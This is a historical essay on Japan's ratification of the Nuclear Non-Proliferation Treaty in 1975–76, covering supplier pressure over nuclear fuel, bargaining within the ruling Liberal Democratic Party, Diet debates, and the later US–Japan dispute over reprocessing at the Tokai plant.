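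By this time the officials had an answer to the Egyptian and Israeli precedent. They noted reports that Washington was demanding stricter safeguards from the two countries than the NPT required. Washington had also said it would favour NPT members in technical cooperation, and international opinion was moving towards stronger measures. The officials concluded that the disadvantages of staying outside "may increase in the future". Although they wrote the paper to persuade, they did not claim that anyone had threatened to stop Japan's fuel.

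### American hints

The Americans also preferred to talk about the advantages of ratifying. When Ingersoll formally asked for ratification in February 1975, he said it would give Japan more weight with supplier countries. Kissinger's message about easier exports that September was more direct. But in O'Mahoney's account, neither man named a contract that Washington would cancel or a date when deliveries would stop.

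Iklé came closer to a warning in early 1976, when he addressed a group of Diet members in Washington. Three of them sat on the Foreign Affairs Committee of Japan's House of Representatives, which was then discussing the treaty. He told them it would be much easier to keep the support of Congress and the American public for nuclear trade with NPT members. The argument was believable because Congress had just shown over Egypt and Israel that it could obstruct a sale. It also let the administration blame others for any trouble that followed.

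The United States never used its control over fuel to force a decision on Japan before the late 1970s, according to a JAEA study of how American policy affected Japan's fuel cycle. O'Mahoney suggests that Washington's alliances made it harder for it to be as blunt as Canada, since a dispute over uranium could spread to other matters. The United States had also kept supplying Japan for years after Japan signed the treaty without ratifying it, which made a threat to suddenly stop less credible.

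Japan's fuel was never cut off, but the danger may still have been real, because a supplier doesn't have to act on a threat if the country ratifies for fear of losing its fuel. O'Mahoney uses this point to answer a 2009 study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that NPT members were on average no more likely than other countries to receive civilian nuclear technology. The countries with most to lose may have joined before any supplier refused them. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test on Japan alone, because the United States would have sold Japan fuel whether the threat had worked or had never existed.

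### Alarm in the Japanese industry

In 1975 the main supplier governments began meeting in London to agree on common nuclear export rules. Japan took part, since its companies were starting to make nuclear equipment as well as buy it. Common rules would make it harder for a buyer facing one supplier's strict terms to find a more lenient supplier.

By February 1976 the meetings and other signs of stricter export controls had convinced people in Japanese industry that future supplies of nuclear material were "related to action on NPT", according to an American embassy cable. The director of the atomic energy division at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry said that companies were alarmed by the strict rules for non-members.

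The government used the same argument in the Diet. Ogawa's study of the May 1975 and March 1976 debates, cited by O'Mahoney, lists the future of the nuclear industry among the four main issues. A government representative told the House of Representatives' Foreign Affairs Committee that suppliers had become stricter with non-members since India's test, and that Japan's nuclear power would suffer if the country did not ratify the treaty.

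This is good evidence that officials and companies took the risk seriously, but weaker evidence that it decided the matter, because a government chooses arguments it expects to win votes. A warning about electricity could appeal to a conservative who disliked the treaty and did not care what other countries thought of Japan. The Industrial Forum had the clearest commercial interest, yet its February 1975 appeal opened with the need to strengthen international order after India's nuclear explosion.

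### Would supply have continued anyway?

Professor Nozawa's objection was legally sound, since the existing inspections probably satisfied Article III.2 and the fuel agreements with the United States and Canada did not depend on NPT membership. If suppliers later insisted that everything be inspected, Japan could have offered to place the small uninspected remainder under safeguards. The United States was asking Egypt and Israel for much the same thing.

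It would have been politically awkward for Japan to keep defending a position in which it accepted all the inspections that treaty members accept but refused to promise not to make nuclear weapons. Foreign governments would have asked why it wanted to remain free to make them, and the more openly LDP politicians talked about a nuclear option, the harder that question would have been to answer. Japan would also have had to defend its position again whenever a supplier revised its rules or a contract came up for approval.

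Japan probably would have kept receiving nuclear fuel for some years if it had stayed outside the treaty. But it risked worse terms on new contracts and less access to advanced technology while it was planning to build many more reactors. Because Japan had one main source of enriched uranium, even a small chance of interruption mattered, and ratification could reduce it.

### Canada before and after ratification

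Canada tied nuclear exports to the treaty more openly than the United States. It had made ratification a condition of supplies to Italy and South Korea. American intelligence reported in March 1975 that Canada was insisting on ratification before any nuclear deal. On 19 April 1976, five weeks before the Diet finished approving the treaty, the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that Canada was linking uranium supplies to ratification.

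Judging by the timing, Canada may have helped the government secure the final votes, but its involvement came too late to explain the decision to submit the treaty to the Diet. In Japan's case, O'Mahoney cites only earlier writers' conjecture that continued access to Canadian uranium mattered.

Canadian practice was also looser than the stated policy. In early 1975 Uranium Canada, a state-owned company, began renegotiating the prices of uranium due for delivery between 1975 and 1981. The government approved the resulting agreement with Tohoku, a Japanese customer, in December 1975, half a year before Japan ratified. Two months later it approved one with Spanish power companies, although Spain did not join the NPT until 1987. These agreements revised existing contracts, and Canada may well have been stricter about new ones. But the approvals show that Canada was willing to keep delivering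 uranium to countries that had not ratified.

Canada stopped selling natural uranium to Japan only after Japan had joined the treaty. It tightened its export policy again in December 1976, and in January 1977 it opened talks on revising its agreement with Japan. According to JAEA, it imposed an embargo while the talks continued. Canada wanted a say in the handling of uranium that other countries had enriched, any enrichment above 20 per cent, and the storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The two governments signed a revised agreement in August 1978.

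Japan was no more certain of American fuel. In October 1976, only months after Japan ratified, President Ford announced a policy that opposed commercial reprocessing and threatened to cut off fuel to any country that broke its safeguards agreements. When an opposition member asked about the policy in the Diet in February 1977, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda indicated that he might ask President Jimmy Carter for a stable supply of enriched uranium at their meeting the following month, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Japanese may ask U.S. for stable uranium flow*.

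## What did the ruling party demand before the vote?

By 1975 the treaty's most important opponents were in the governing Liberal Democratic Party. They wanted a fresh American promise to defend Japan, stronger Japanese defences and a better national inspection system before they would let the cabinet send the treaty to the Diet. Foreign Minister Miyazawa brought the promise back from Washington in April 1975. This helped get the treaty into the Diet, but the two houses took another year to approve it.

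### How a treaty got out of the party

The LDP had a majority in the House of Representatives and about half the seats in the House of Councillors, so a treaty the whole party supported was fairly sure to pass. The hard bargaining took place earlier, within the party. A proposal went first to the party's divisions, which corresponded to the ministries, and to its research commissions, which dealt with broader subjects such as national security. It then went to the Policy Research Council and finally to the General Council, which by custom decided unanimously. A determined minority could hold up a treaty at any of these stages without voting against it in public.

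By mid-April 1975 the party's vice-president and secretary-general had agreed that the cabinet could submit the NPT, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *NPT Issue (Briefing of Minister Miyazawa's Visit to the United States)* (1975). The relevant divisions and commissions planned to meet jointly on 18 April, and the General Council was to decide on the 22nd. The ministry was in a hurry because the treaty's first review conference would open in Geneva in May. Kiichi Arita, who chaired the commission on national security, warned the ministry to be careful. Some members resented earlier joint meetings where a few people had left the decision to the chairmen while their colleagues were away campaigning.

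Prime Minister Miki was badly placed to overrule such complaints. He had taken office in December 1974, after a scandal over Tanaka's finances, because the party's vice-president, Etsusaburo Shiina, chose him as a compromise. At the end of that month Miki's faction had 47 members in the two houses, compared with 90 in Tanaka's, 80 in Takeo Fukuda's, 63 in Masayoshi Ohira's and 42 in Nakasone's. Miki therefore needed his rivals' followers to pass anything. Miyazawa was useful to him within the party as well as in Washington, because he belonged to Ohira's faction, which had helped bring Miki to power and kept supporting him during the ratification process (Frankel, *Domestic politics of Japan's foreign policy*, 1977).

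The treaty's supporters included Miki, Miyazawa, the Foreign Ministry and the nuclear industry. Among its opponents, some on the party's right wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons. Others doubted that Japan could build an inspection system good enough to earn equal treatment with Euratom, or thought that Washington no longer cared whether Japan ratified. Arita shared several of these worries, but neither he nor Naokichi Kitazawa, who chaired the commission on foreign affairs, rejected the treaty. They were willing to help win the party's approval if the government gave them something in return.

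Civil servants did much of the persuading. Frankel observed that the most senior officials in each part of the Foreign Ministry seemed to spend most of their time helping the government with domestic politics. In April 1975, for example, Deputy Minister Okawara called on the party's leaders one after another.

### Three points from Washington

Miyazawa met Kissinger on 11 April 1975, as North Vietnamese forces were closing in on Saigon. Japanese officials had prepared notes for the meeting, and the two governments confirmed the wording of three points:

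1. Keeping the Security Treaty serves the long-term interests of both countries, and American nuclear capability is an important deterrent to attacks on Japan.
2. The United States will continue to keep its pledge to defend Japan against armed attack by either nuclear or conventional forces.
3. Japan will continue to carry out its own duties under the Security Treaty.

The American commitments appear in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Opening Statement regarding the Minister for Foreign Affairs Miyazawa's Visit* (1975), and the Japanese commitment is in the ministry's later brief for Miki, *Prime Minister Miki* (1975). President Ford also reaffirmed the points when he met Miyazawa.

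On 14 April Miyazawa told Arita, Kitazawa and the heads of two party divisions that the wording was agreed, but asked them to act as if the whole exchange had been oral. The Japanese Foreign Ministry recorded no reason for this request, though Okawara's advice at the same meeting suggests one. He thought it wise to tell outsiders, including the Diet, that the two governments had made no new decisions and only confirmed old ones. A negotiated text would have looked like a new commitment, and the opposition could have demanded to see it and asked what Japan had promised in return.

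Arita then asked whether Kissinger wanted Japan to ratify as soon as possible. Miyazawa answered cautiously that Japan should judge for itself and that the Americans seemed reluctant to speak out, though he sensed they wanted Japan to join. The head of the ministry's American bureau added that Washington had expressed strong interest. According to the notes, neither man mentioned that Ingersoll had formally asked for early ratification seven weeks before. They may have wanted to reassure people who thought Washington was indifferent without offending people who would resent American pressure.

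### What else the chairmen wanted

Arita wanted the American promise made public. He had already told Miki that the joint statement from the prime minister's coming visit to the United States should build on Miyazawa's talks, and that he wanted to "presuppose this in settling the Party regarding NPT ratification". Miki had agreed. Arita now asked Miyazawa to at least tell the meeting on 18 April that such a statement was in preparation.

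This reversed the party's position of two years before. The Japan Times reported that the government left a promise to ratify out of the 1973 Tanaka–Nixon statement because the LDP was divided. In 1975 the treaty's doubters themselves asked for a joint statement, but they wanted it to contain an American promise.

The chairmen's other demands were for the Japanese government to meet.

**Nuclear weapons on American ships.** Many members of Arita's group wanted to keep only two of Japan's three non-nuclear principles and drop the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. Arita accepted that dropping the ban would cause an unnecessary uproar, so he asked the government to keep all three principles but interpret them "in accordance with the directions of the two". He particularly objected that a rule about Japanese land had come to cover Japanese waters too, and he expected the coming revision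 of the law of the sea to be a turning point. Countries were then negotiating wider territorial seas, which would bring more of the routes used by American warships under Japan's ban.

The government's public position left little room to interpret the ban on nuclear weapons more loosely. Under notes exchanged with Washington in 1960, the United States had to consult Japan before making a major change in the equipment of its forces there. The government held that this rule covered any introduction of nuclear weapons and that Japan would always refuse, according to JAEA. The notes of the April meeting contain no promise from Miyazawa to loosen that interpretation. In 1977, however, Japan widened its territorial sea to twelve nautical miles but kept the old three-mile limit in five international straits, which left a passage outside Japanese waters.

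**Stronger defence.** Arita thought Japan's security depended on how far it strengthened its own arrangements. He dismissed the National Defence Council, the cabinet-level body for defence policy, as having little significance, and wanted something closer to the American National Security Council. He also thought that Japan needed to decide in advance what to do in an emergency, but that the ministries would not cooperate. Miki had told Arita privately that he agreed and asked him not to repeat this. Kitazawa wanted Japan to build up its own forces and fully honour its obligations over American bases, because he thought a security treaty was worth little unless both sides trusted each other to carry it out.

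Miyazawa could offer these two a first step. He had invited the American defence secretary, James Schlesinger, to Japan at the request of Michita Sakata, the minister responsible for defence. By July the Japanese Foreign Ministry was advising Miki to tell Ford that Japan and the United States needed a framework for defence cooperation. Its officials admitted in the same brief that the two countries had no specific arrangements for defending Japan together in an emergency. The two governments set up a subcommittee to plan such cooperation in July 1976, a month after Japan ratified the NPT.

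**A better inspection system.** Arita reported the argument that equal treatment with Euratom would mean nothing until Japan had a real inspection system of its own. The criticism was fair, because the safeguards draft made equality depend on the quality of the Japanese system. Arita did not want to leave the work to nuclear companies, and proposed involving scholars who opposed the treaty. That would have made the system more independent and given some of the critics a stake in it. He asked Miyazawa to show personal determination on inspections at the closed party meeting, where Miyazawa could go into more detail than in the Diet.

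Kitazawa was less worried about inspection. He thought Japan had fallen well behind West Germany in nuclear energy and should spend more on it. He also thought Japan would lose nothing by joining the treaty and receiving foreign cooperation.

### Matsuno, Nakasone and Shiina

On 15 April Okawara presented the three points to three of the party's most senior men. The Wilson Center has published the ministry's notes on the talks.

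Raizo Matsuno, who chaired the Policy Research Council, called the result of Miyazawa's visit very good and said he would try to have the General Council reach a decision on the 22nd. His response is the clearest evidence that the American pledge helped the treaty through the party, though he may have been ready to support it anyway.

Nakasone, the secretary-general, was much harder to please. He accepted submitting the treaty to the Diet, but said ratification would depend on Japan's diplomatic efforts and on the review conference's resolutions. He wanted all the nuclear-weapon states to promise not to attack countries without nuclear weapons. He had raised this with Kissinger in Tokyo the previous November. Kissinger had pointed to the military balance with the Warsaw Pact, since NATO relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first against the Pact's larger conventional army. Nakasone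 accepted that this was a problem for West Germany, but thought Japan was in a different position. He also wanted more nuclear-weapon-free zones like the one in Latin America, and complained that the Foreign Ministry had not studied the question enough.

Nakasone's condition could have been sincere, a way to delay the treaty, or both. Habib and Lord had complained in February that he was using Kissinger's remarks to show that Washington did not care about ratification. But the promise he asked for in April was one Japan had already demanded in its 1970 statement.

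Shiina, the vice-president, asked what anyone was doing to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Okawara cited the strict terms that Washington was now demanding from Egypt and Israel. Shiina had also heard that Japan's ratification was a low priority for the United States. Okawara guessed that this came from an American professor named Hellmann, and doubted that Hellmann spoke for the American government. He thought Washington spoke mildly to avoid accusations of interference, but strongly wanted countries to ratify. Nixon's advice to Sato three years earlier that Japan might take its time was therefore still causing trouble, whether or not Shiina knew that it was the source of the story.

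### Resolution 255 and the review conference

The NPT does not protect its members against nuclear attack. To fill this gap, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain declared on 17 June 1968 that if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons, they would seek immediate United Nations Security Council action to help it. In Resolution 255, adopted on 19 June, the Council recognised that such an attack or threat would require its members to act under the United Nations Charter.

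This was weak protection for Japan, which had most reason to fear the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union could veto any action, and so could China after the Beijing government took over the Chinese seat in 1971. Nakasone raised a different objection, that the resolution described what should happen after an attack or threat, but no nuclear power had promised not to attack. In a January 1975 paper held in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Foreign Ministry officials could say only that nothing had yet happened to put the resolution to use.

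Japan hoped to get something better at the review conference. The non-aligned countries wanted to add a protocol to the NPT in which the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. This appeared close to what Nakasone wanted, but the Japanese Foreign Ministry opposed it. In *Foreign Minister Miyazawa-Secretary of State Kissinger* (1975), its talking points for the two men's meeting, the ministry called such proposals radical and insisted that nothing should upset a nuclear balance that rested on American deterrence. Japan depended on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and an absolute promise would have stopped the United States from threatening to use them against a non-nuclear country that attacked Japan or South Korea with conventional forces.

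The ministry's draft resolution tried to avoid this conflict. It had three main elements:

- It stressed that all the nuclear-weapon states had a high responsibility for the security of countries without nuclear weapons.
- It asked them to refrain, in accordance with the Charter, from using or threatening force with nuclear or non-nuclear weapons.
- It supported Resolution 255.

The text referred to the Charter, which allows self-defence, so a country could support the text and still plan to use nuclear weapons against an aggressor. The ministry's disarmament office thought the draft would satisfy Nakasone "to some extent", but did not know whether Washington would support it. American officials sympathised, but thought putting the text forward too early would be tactically awkward.

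Japan attended the May conference without a vote. Its delegate told the other countries that their conclusions would closely affect the Diet's decision, according to JAEA. He asked the nuclear powers to disarm and to do more for the security of others, and called on all countries, including those outside the treaty, to refrain from all nuclear explosions. This last appeal was a response to India's test and was stricter than Japan's earlier position, when it had tried to keep peaceful explosions possible.

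The conference did not give Japan a new guarantee. Its final declaration drew attention to the American and British decision to stand by their 1968 declaration, and urged all states to refrain from force in terms close to those of the Japanese draft. The Japanese Foreign Ministry nevertheless told Miki in July that Japan could be satisfied with the declaration, which had helped the case for ratification. This assessment was generous, since Nakasone had asked the nuclear powers for a promise and the declaration contained only an appeal. But the government could now claim to have made the diplomatic effort that he demanded.

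### Was the American pledge new?

Miki and Ford met in Washington in early August 1975. In the joint announcement of 6 August, Ford assured Miki that the United States would continue to honour its commitment if Japan came under attack, "whether by nuclear or conventional forces". This gave the chairmen the public statement Arita had asked for in April.

Kissinger promised only that the United States would go on keeping an existing pledge. The Security Treaty already covered armed attack without distinguishing between weapons, and President Johnson had told Sato in January 1965 that the United States would defend Japan against any armed attack from outside. Kissinger did not say that the United States would answer a nuclear attack on Japan with nuclear weapons, although he and Miyazawa agreed that those weapons helped deter such an attack. The alliance could also still end while the NPT bound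 Japan.

The American assurance was more explicit than before. Japanese officials no longer had to argue that a nuclear attack was one kind of armed attack, because an American president had publicly mentioned nuclear forces to a Japanese prime minister.

A restatement of the American commitment could still change minds in the LDP, because members doubted American intentions more than the text of the Security Treaty. South Vietnam, which the United States had supported for two decades, collapsed at the end of April 1975, so a politician who had trusted the commitment in 1970 had some reason to want to hear it again. The pledge also made it harder to claim that Washington would rather see Japan keep its own nuclear option. Members who had resisted the NPT for years could now say that they had held out for a better guarantee and obtained one, which was easier on their pride than admitting that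 they had changed their minds.

The third agreed point may have helped win over the party's defence specialists. By confirming its duties under the Security Treaty, Japan gave Kitazawa and others an argument for more defence spending and closer military cooperation. The opposition would have disliked this, giving the ministry another reason to play down the written text.

The pledge probably had a limited effect. The party's leaders had approved submission to the Diet by 14 April, the day Miyazawa reported back, so some of them may have decided before they knew the wording. Ford was also repeating a promise Kissinger had made four months earlier, and by then the treaty had already failed to get through one session of the Diet.

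### Why the 1975 session failed

The cabinet submitted the treaty in the spring of 1975, and the Diet debated it in May. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries ratified on 2 May, so Japan could no longer say it was waiting for them. But the ordinary session ended in early July without approval, and the treaty was left for the next session.

The Japanese Foreign Ministry prepared an explanation of the delay in case Ford asked. Miki was to express regret and say that the treaty needed sufficient discussion and wide public support. He was to add that public interest was high, which would help later, and that the government was determined to ratify at the next session. The explanation did not mention divisions in the LDP, but it was partly true. Kitazawa had warned in April that the party had discussed the treaty in secret, but the Diet would discuss it in public. He said the government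 needed a consensus that would persuade people that joining was better. Miki had told him the same.

After more than five years of delay, the party had also left the Diet too little time, about ten weeks, to consider a treaty that would bind Japan for two decades. The government also missed its next target, which was approval in the autumn session of 1975.

### Why the 1976 session succeeded

The future of nuclear energy was only one of the four main issues in the Diet, according to Ogawa's study of the debates, cited in *The Smiling Buddha effect*. Miki's ministers also had to justify the conditions Japan had set in 1970. According to JAEA, the government pointed to the prospect of inspections equal to Euratom's, American and Soviet disarmament efforts, and the Security Council's resolution on the security of non-nuclear states. That resolution, Resolution 255, was a poor example of progress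 because the Council had adopted it twenty months before Japan signed the treaty.

In February 1976 Lockheed, an American aircraft manufacturer, admitted paying bribes to sell aircraft in Japan. This new scandal weakened the government and disrupted the Diet for weeks. Miki insisted on a full investigation, which angered many in his party, especially in Tanaka's faction. By May Shiina, who had chosen Miki as prime minister, was organising a campaign to remove him. Frankel found that in the later stages of ratification, as Miki fought for his political survival, he invited small groups of newly elected members to private dinners and stopped others in corridors and lobbies to ask for their support.

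The opposition parties were a smaller obstacle than the LDP. In its August 1974 table of arguments, the Japanese Foreign Ministry named only one of them, the Communist Party. Critics in other parties could support the treaty more easily if the Diet attached its own demands. The foreign affairs committees of both houses did this in very similar resolutions, the House of Representatives' committee on 27 April 1976, after voting on the treaty, and the House of Councillors' committee on 21 May. The full House of Councillors completed the Diet's approval on 24 May, the last day of the session.

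*The Smiling Buddha effect* attributes the conjecture that Canadian uranium mattered to Endicott's study of the 1975–76 debate, published in *Asian Survey* in 1977. Since the ordinary session of 1975, the American pledge had also become public, and the main supplier countries had begun to agree on common export rules. Both changes strengthened Miki's case, so it is difficult to say which won over the last doubters. The pledge alone was evidently not enough, because Kissinger had given it before the 1975 session failed.

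In *Statement on the Japanese Diet's Approval for Ratification of the Treaty*, Ford (1976) called the vote "a singularly important event in the life of the treaty". He expected ratification to help Japan's peaceful nuclear work and increase its influence on arms control, but did not mention the defence of Japan.

### What Japan declared on 8 June 1976

Some critics wanted to write their conditions into the ratification itself. Frankel reports that it took some persuasion before they accepted that international law did not allow this and that the qualifications had to go into a separate statement. International law is generally less strict than that, since states may attach reservations to many treaties if these do not defeat the treaty's purpose. But a reservation on inspections or nuclear weapons could have provoked objections from other members and revived the suspicions that Japan wanted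 to end.

The government therefore issued a statement when it deposited its ratification. JAEA reproduces both this statement and the committees' resolutions, which differ in some ways.

| Subject | Committee resolutions, April and May 1976 | Government statement, 8 June 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in Japan | Observe all three non-nuclear principles in every circumstance | Reaffirms the policy of rejecting nuclear armament; does not mention the ban on bringing weapons in |
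| Security of non-nuclear states | Urge the nuclear powers, in every international forum, not to use or threaten force against them | Notes Resolution 255, hopes for further measures and asks all states to refrain from force |
| Disarmament | Press for the abolition of nuclear weapons and a ban on all tests, including underground ones | Asks for reductions and a comprehensive test ban; urges France and China to join the treaty |
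| Nuclear-weapon-free zones | Work for them internationally | Not mentioned |
| Nuclear energy | Ensure safety, quickly develop the national inspection system and secure a stable fuel supply | Calls for international cooperation and no discrimination against Japan |

The committees instructed the government to provide the inspection system Arita wanted, and they met Nakasone's demand for nuclear-weapon-free zones. Arita had also asked the government for a loose interpretation of the ban on introducing nuclear weapons, one of the non-nuclear principles, but both committees told it to observe the ban in all cases. The resolutions were not law, but later governments cited the Diet's resolutions as a reason Japan did not need a law on the principles. The statement to other countries was more flexible, because it promised only that Japan would not arm itself with nuclear weapons.

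The government also dropped its 1970 statement's reference to the right to withdraw, although officials had used that right to reassure the treaty's critics at home. Japan became the treaty's 97th party when it deposited its instrument of ratification, according to ATOMICA (1998).

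## Did Japan have a promise on reprocessing when it ratified?

As far as the known records show, Japan ratified the NPT without an American promise on reprocessing. The treaty gave it a general right to develop nuclear energy, and its agreement with the United States allowed reprocessing in Japan if both governments first found that safeguards would work. Within five months of ratification, the US government had turned against commercial reprocessing and wanted to discuss that finding. Japan started its Tokai plant in September 1977, with permission to reprocess a limited amount of American fuel, and did not get long-term consent until 1988.

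### The 1968 agreement

The nuclear cooperation agreement of February 1968 improved Japan's position by allowing it to reprocess American-supplied fuel in Japan. Under the previous agreement, signed in 1958, Japan had to send the fuel for reprocessing to the US Atomic Energy Commission's plants or to others that the commission accepted. Article VIII F of the new agreement, in the text published by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, made reprocessing in Japan conditional on "a joint determination of the Parties" that the agreement's safeguards provisions "may be effectively applied".

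The determination was joint, so either government could block it. The clause set no deadline and did not define "effectively". It covered any spent fuel containing American material, which was most of the spent fuel Japan's reactors would produce.

Japanese negotiators objected to the clause at the time. The Americans explained that they wanted to keep the right to judge whether safeguards at a Japanese plant were effective (Yamamura, Suda et al., 2014, *Study on the Effect of the U.S. Non-proliferation Policy*). Both governments therefore understood the determination as a technical finding about whether inspectors could do their job. On that understanding, Japan could expect approval if it gave the IAEA good access to the plant.

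Washington had also urged Japan in the late 1960s to build the Tokai reprocessing plant, according to the State Department's *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, a briefing paper from November 1980. When the two governments amended their agreement in March 1973, they expanded the supply of enriched uranium but changed only the number of the reprocessing clause, which became VIII C. Japan was still withholding ratification and could have asked for more on reprocessing, but it had little reason then to expect a dispute.

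Euratom's agreement with the United States had no such clause, so its members could reprocess American-origin fuel without prior American approval.

### Was there a promise?

Toki's *Sixty Years After the Nuclear Devastation, Japan's Role in the NPT* links the supposed American promise of non-interference to Japan's signature in 1970, not to its ratification six years later. Such a promise would also be hard to reconcile with the 1968 agreement, under which the United States kept the right to withhold its consent to reprocessing. The claim may have grown out of American encouragement to build the Tokai plant, but that encouragement would not by itself have committed the United States to let the plant use American fuel.

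The records from the years before ratification contain many American statements on subjects other than reprocessing. Kissinger's three points of April 1975 dealt with defence, and in a message that September he mentioned easier exports of nuclear materials and equipment. When Ford welcomed the Diet's vote in May 1976, he spoke of Japan's peaceful nuclear work in general but did not mention reprocessing.

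Japan had grounds to expect that it could reprocess. Reprocessing was then a normal part of plans for nuclear power, so Japan could read the right in Article IV of the NPT as covering it, in line with its 1970 statement. But Article IV does not oblige a supplier to let a customer use its fuel however the customer wants, and Japan had accepted the American condition two years before it signed the treaty. As far as these records show, the United States never endorsed Japan's broader reading in return for ratification.

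### The test changes

Ford announced his stricter policy on reprocessing in October 1976, and in November his administration asked Japan for talks on the joint determination. Japan gave no public reply. It pressed Ford's officials for an early decision while it waited to see what the incoming president, Jimmy Carter, would do.

Carter had campaigned on the dangers of plutonium, and he went further than Ford. In April 1977 he announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing. He wanted other countries to pause reprocessing too and to join the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), a study of less dangerous ways to use nuclear fuel.

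American officials objected to reprocessing mainly because a government with a stock of separated plutonium could end its safeguards agreement and use the material for weapons. Inspectors may detect that a country is diverting plutonium, but better inspection could not prevent such a withdrawal. An early paper in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018), a collection of American documents, described the danger as "withdrawal from or abrogation of safeguards agreements". Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that American policy assumed that reprocessing "by its very nature cannot be adequately safeguarded". He therefore wanted to avoid a finding that safeguards at Japan's Tokai plant would be effective.

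The wording of the 1968 clause had not changed, but Japan now faced a much harder test. On the original understanding, Japan could satisfy the United States by accepting thorough inspections. But if the concern was that a country might later expel the inspectors, no plant in any non-nuclear-weapon state could pass. NPT membership only partly addressed that concern, because a member can withdraw.

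Asked about his new policy at a press conference on 7 April, Carter said that countries such as Japan and West Germany had "a perfect right to go ahead and continue with their own reprocessing efforts". Joseph Nye, the State Department official in charge of non-proliferation, later denied that this was the policy, but Japanese officials kept quoting the remark.

### Japan's case

The two sides held their first round of talks in the first half of April. At an informal lunch on 14 April, Ryukichi Imai, a nuclear power executive who advised the Japanese Foreign Ministry, outlined a compromise to Nye. The National Security Archive's *Non-Proliferation and Reprocessing in Japan* (1977) contains the record of the lunch and Imai's written draft from the next day.

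Imai offered American officials public support for their main argument. Japan would say that plutonium was closely related to the spread of weapons and that there was no immediate need for it as a commercial fuel. In return, he wanted the United States to:

- recognise Japan's right to develop plutonium technology for fast breeder reactors
- refrain from invoking Article VIII C against the Japanese programme
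- sell Japan an extra three years' stock of enriched uranium
- allow Japan to send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing.

The technology would remain confined to the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan. The basic understanding would be secret.

Imai was now proposing another privileged group that would include Japan, although Japan had complained for years that the NPT divided countries into two classes. The Americans replied that they could not make such a frankly discriminatory statement. They also did not want their first major decision under the new policy to be letting another country reprocess. They hoped that Japan would not force them to rule on safeguards at Tokai, because they would have "extreme difficulty" in making a positive finding.

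Japan's main complaint was that West Germany was treated better. Both countries were American allies that had joined the NPT without nuclear weapons. But West Germany could reprocess American-origin fuel at its experimental plant without asking Washington, while Japan could not reprocess such fuel at Tokai. American officials at first hoped to remove the difference by persuading Euratom's members to stop reprocessing too, but Euratom refused to negotiate.

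Japanese officials also argued on legal grounds that the 1968 agreement let the United States judge only whether safeguards could work, and that Washington should not use this power to force changes in Japan's nuclear programme. American officials privately accepted much of this. Gerard Smith, Carter's new ambassador for non-proliferation, and two colleagues considered a plan that would have kept the Tokai plant closed until Japan altered it to avoid producing pure plutonium. In a paper cited below, they admitted that this would "go far beyond the intent" of the safeguards finding.

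On 17 May the New York Times reported that a Japanese official had hinted at American bad faith. American records from that spring and summer show that Japan's negotiators complained in the talks, citing the better terms for Euratom, the limits of the 1968 clause and Carter's remark about a "perfect right". They said Carter had repeated the remark privately to Prime Minister Fukuda in London, though the State Department's historians found no record of that conversation. Imai's draft also referred vaguely to "past nuclear policies of the United States", probably meaning the earlier encouragement.

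None of these documents shows Japan invoking a promise made in return for ratification. If Japan had received one only a year before, it would have had good reason to cite it now, because Tokai was nearly ready and the dispute had become a major issue in the coming House of Councillors election. Japan's own files could still contain a private assurance, but negotiators with a firmer commitment would have had little reason to rely on a press conference.

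### Washington's four options

Before the second round of talks in early June, Brzezinski sent Carter four options that officials from several agencies had prepared. Two involved coprocessing, which keeps plutonium mixed with uranium, whereas ordinary reprocessing produces pure plutonium. Anyone who wanted the plutonium for a bomb would first have to separate it from the uranium.

| Option | What Japan could do at Tokai | Views in Washington |
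|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reprocess provisionally, in an international experiment to test IAEA safeguards | The State Department and the energy research agency wanted this as a fallback; the Defense Department and the arms control agency opposed it |
| 2 | Do some ordinary reprocessing while also testing coprocessing | The State Department's preferred fallback; the arms control agency feared the precedent |
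| 3 | Operate only with a modified process that produced no pure plutonium | Every agency's first choice, but some doubted that Japan would agree |
| 4 | Keep the plant closed for a fixed period in return for fuel and other benefits | Every agency expected Japan to refuse |

Each option created problems for Carter's policy. Option 1 might have led other countries to think reprocessing was acceptable, and it was uncertain whether the United States could lawfully let the plant run without making a finding on safeguards. Under the other options, Japan would have wanted plutonium from elsewhere for its research on breeder reactors, and the United States might have had to supply the material whose spread it was trying to prevent. The arms control agency calculated that Japan could instead get enough plutonium from the spent fuel of its one British-built reactor, which ran on British-supplied fuel.

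Carter did not mark a choice on the memorandum, but the American delegation was told to explore the third option. Japan objected to the modification, and the two governments agreed to send a joint team of experts to Tokai instead.

The experts worked from 27 June to 11 July and examined fourteen alternatives, none of them attractive. In one of the cheapest, operators would separate the plutonium and then mix it with an equal amount of uranium. This would cost about $240 million and delay fuel for two experimental reactors by five years, yet the operators could easily go back to making pure plutonium. Leaving radioactive waste in the product would make it much harder to steal, but also harder for inspectors to check. The most expensive version of that idea would cost about $2.2 billion and delay a planned demonstration reactor by 12 to 14 years.

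### Mansfield's warning

Mike Mansfield, a former Senate Democratic leader, arrived in Tokyo as American ambassador that summer. In July he warned Carter that the dispute could damage relations with Japan and urged him to compromise quickly. According to The Japan Times, Mansfield argued that it would look bad to let Britain, France and West Germany reprocess while showing distrust of Japan. He also reminded Carter how much energy mattered to a country with few resources. Carter wrote in the margin that he would decide on a compromise soon.

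The results of the joint study probably mattered as much as Mansfield's appeal. In August Carter still disliked making an exception, but his officials had lost confidence in the technical alternatives. On 30 July Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) had told Secretary of State Cyrus Vance that no alternative was foolproof, in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*. They recommended letting Japan reprocess about 70 tonnes in the ordinary way if it agreed to a major coprocessing experiment afterwards.

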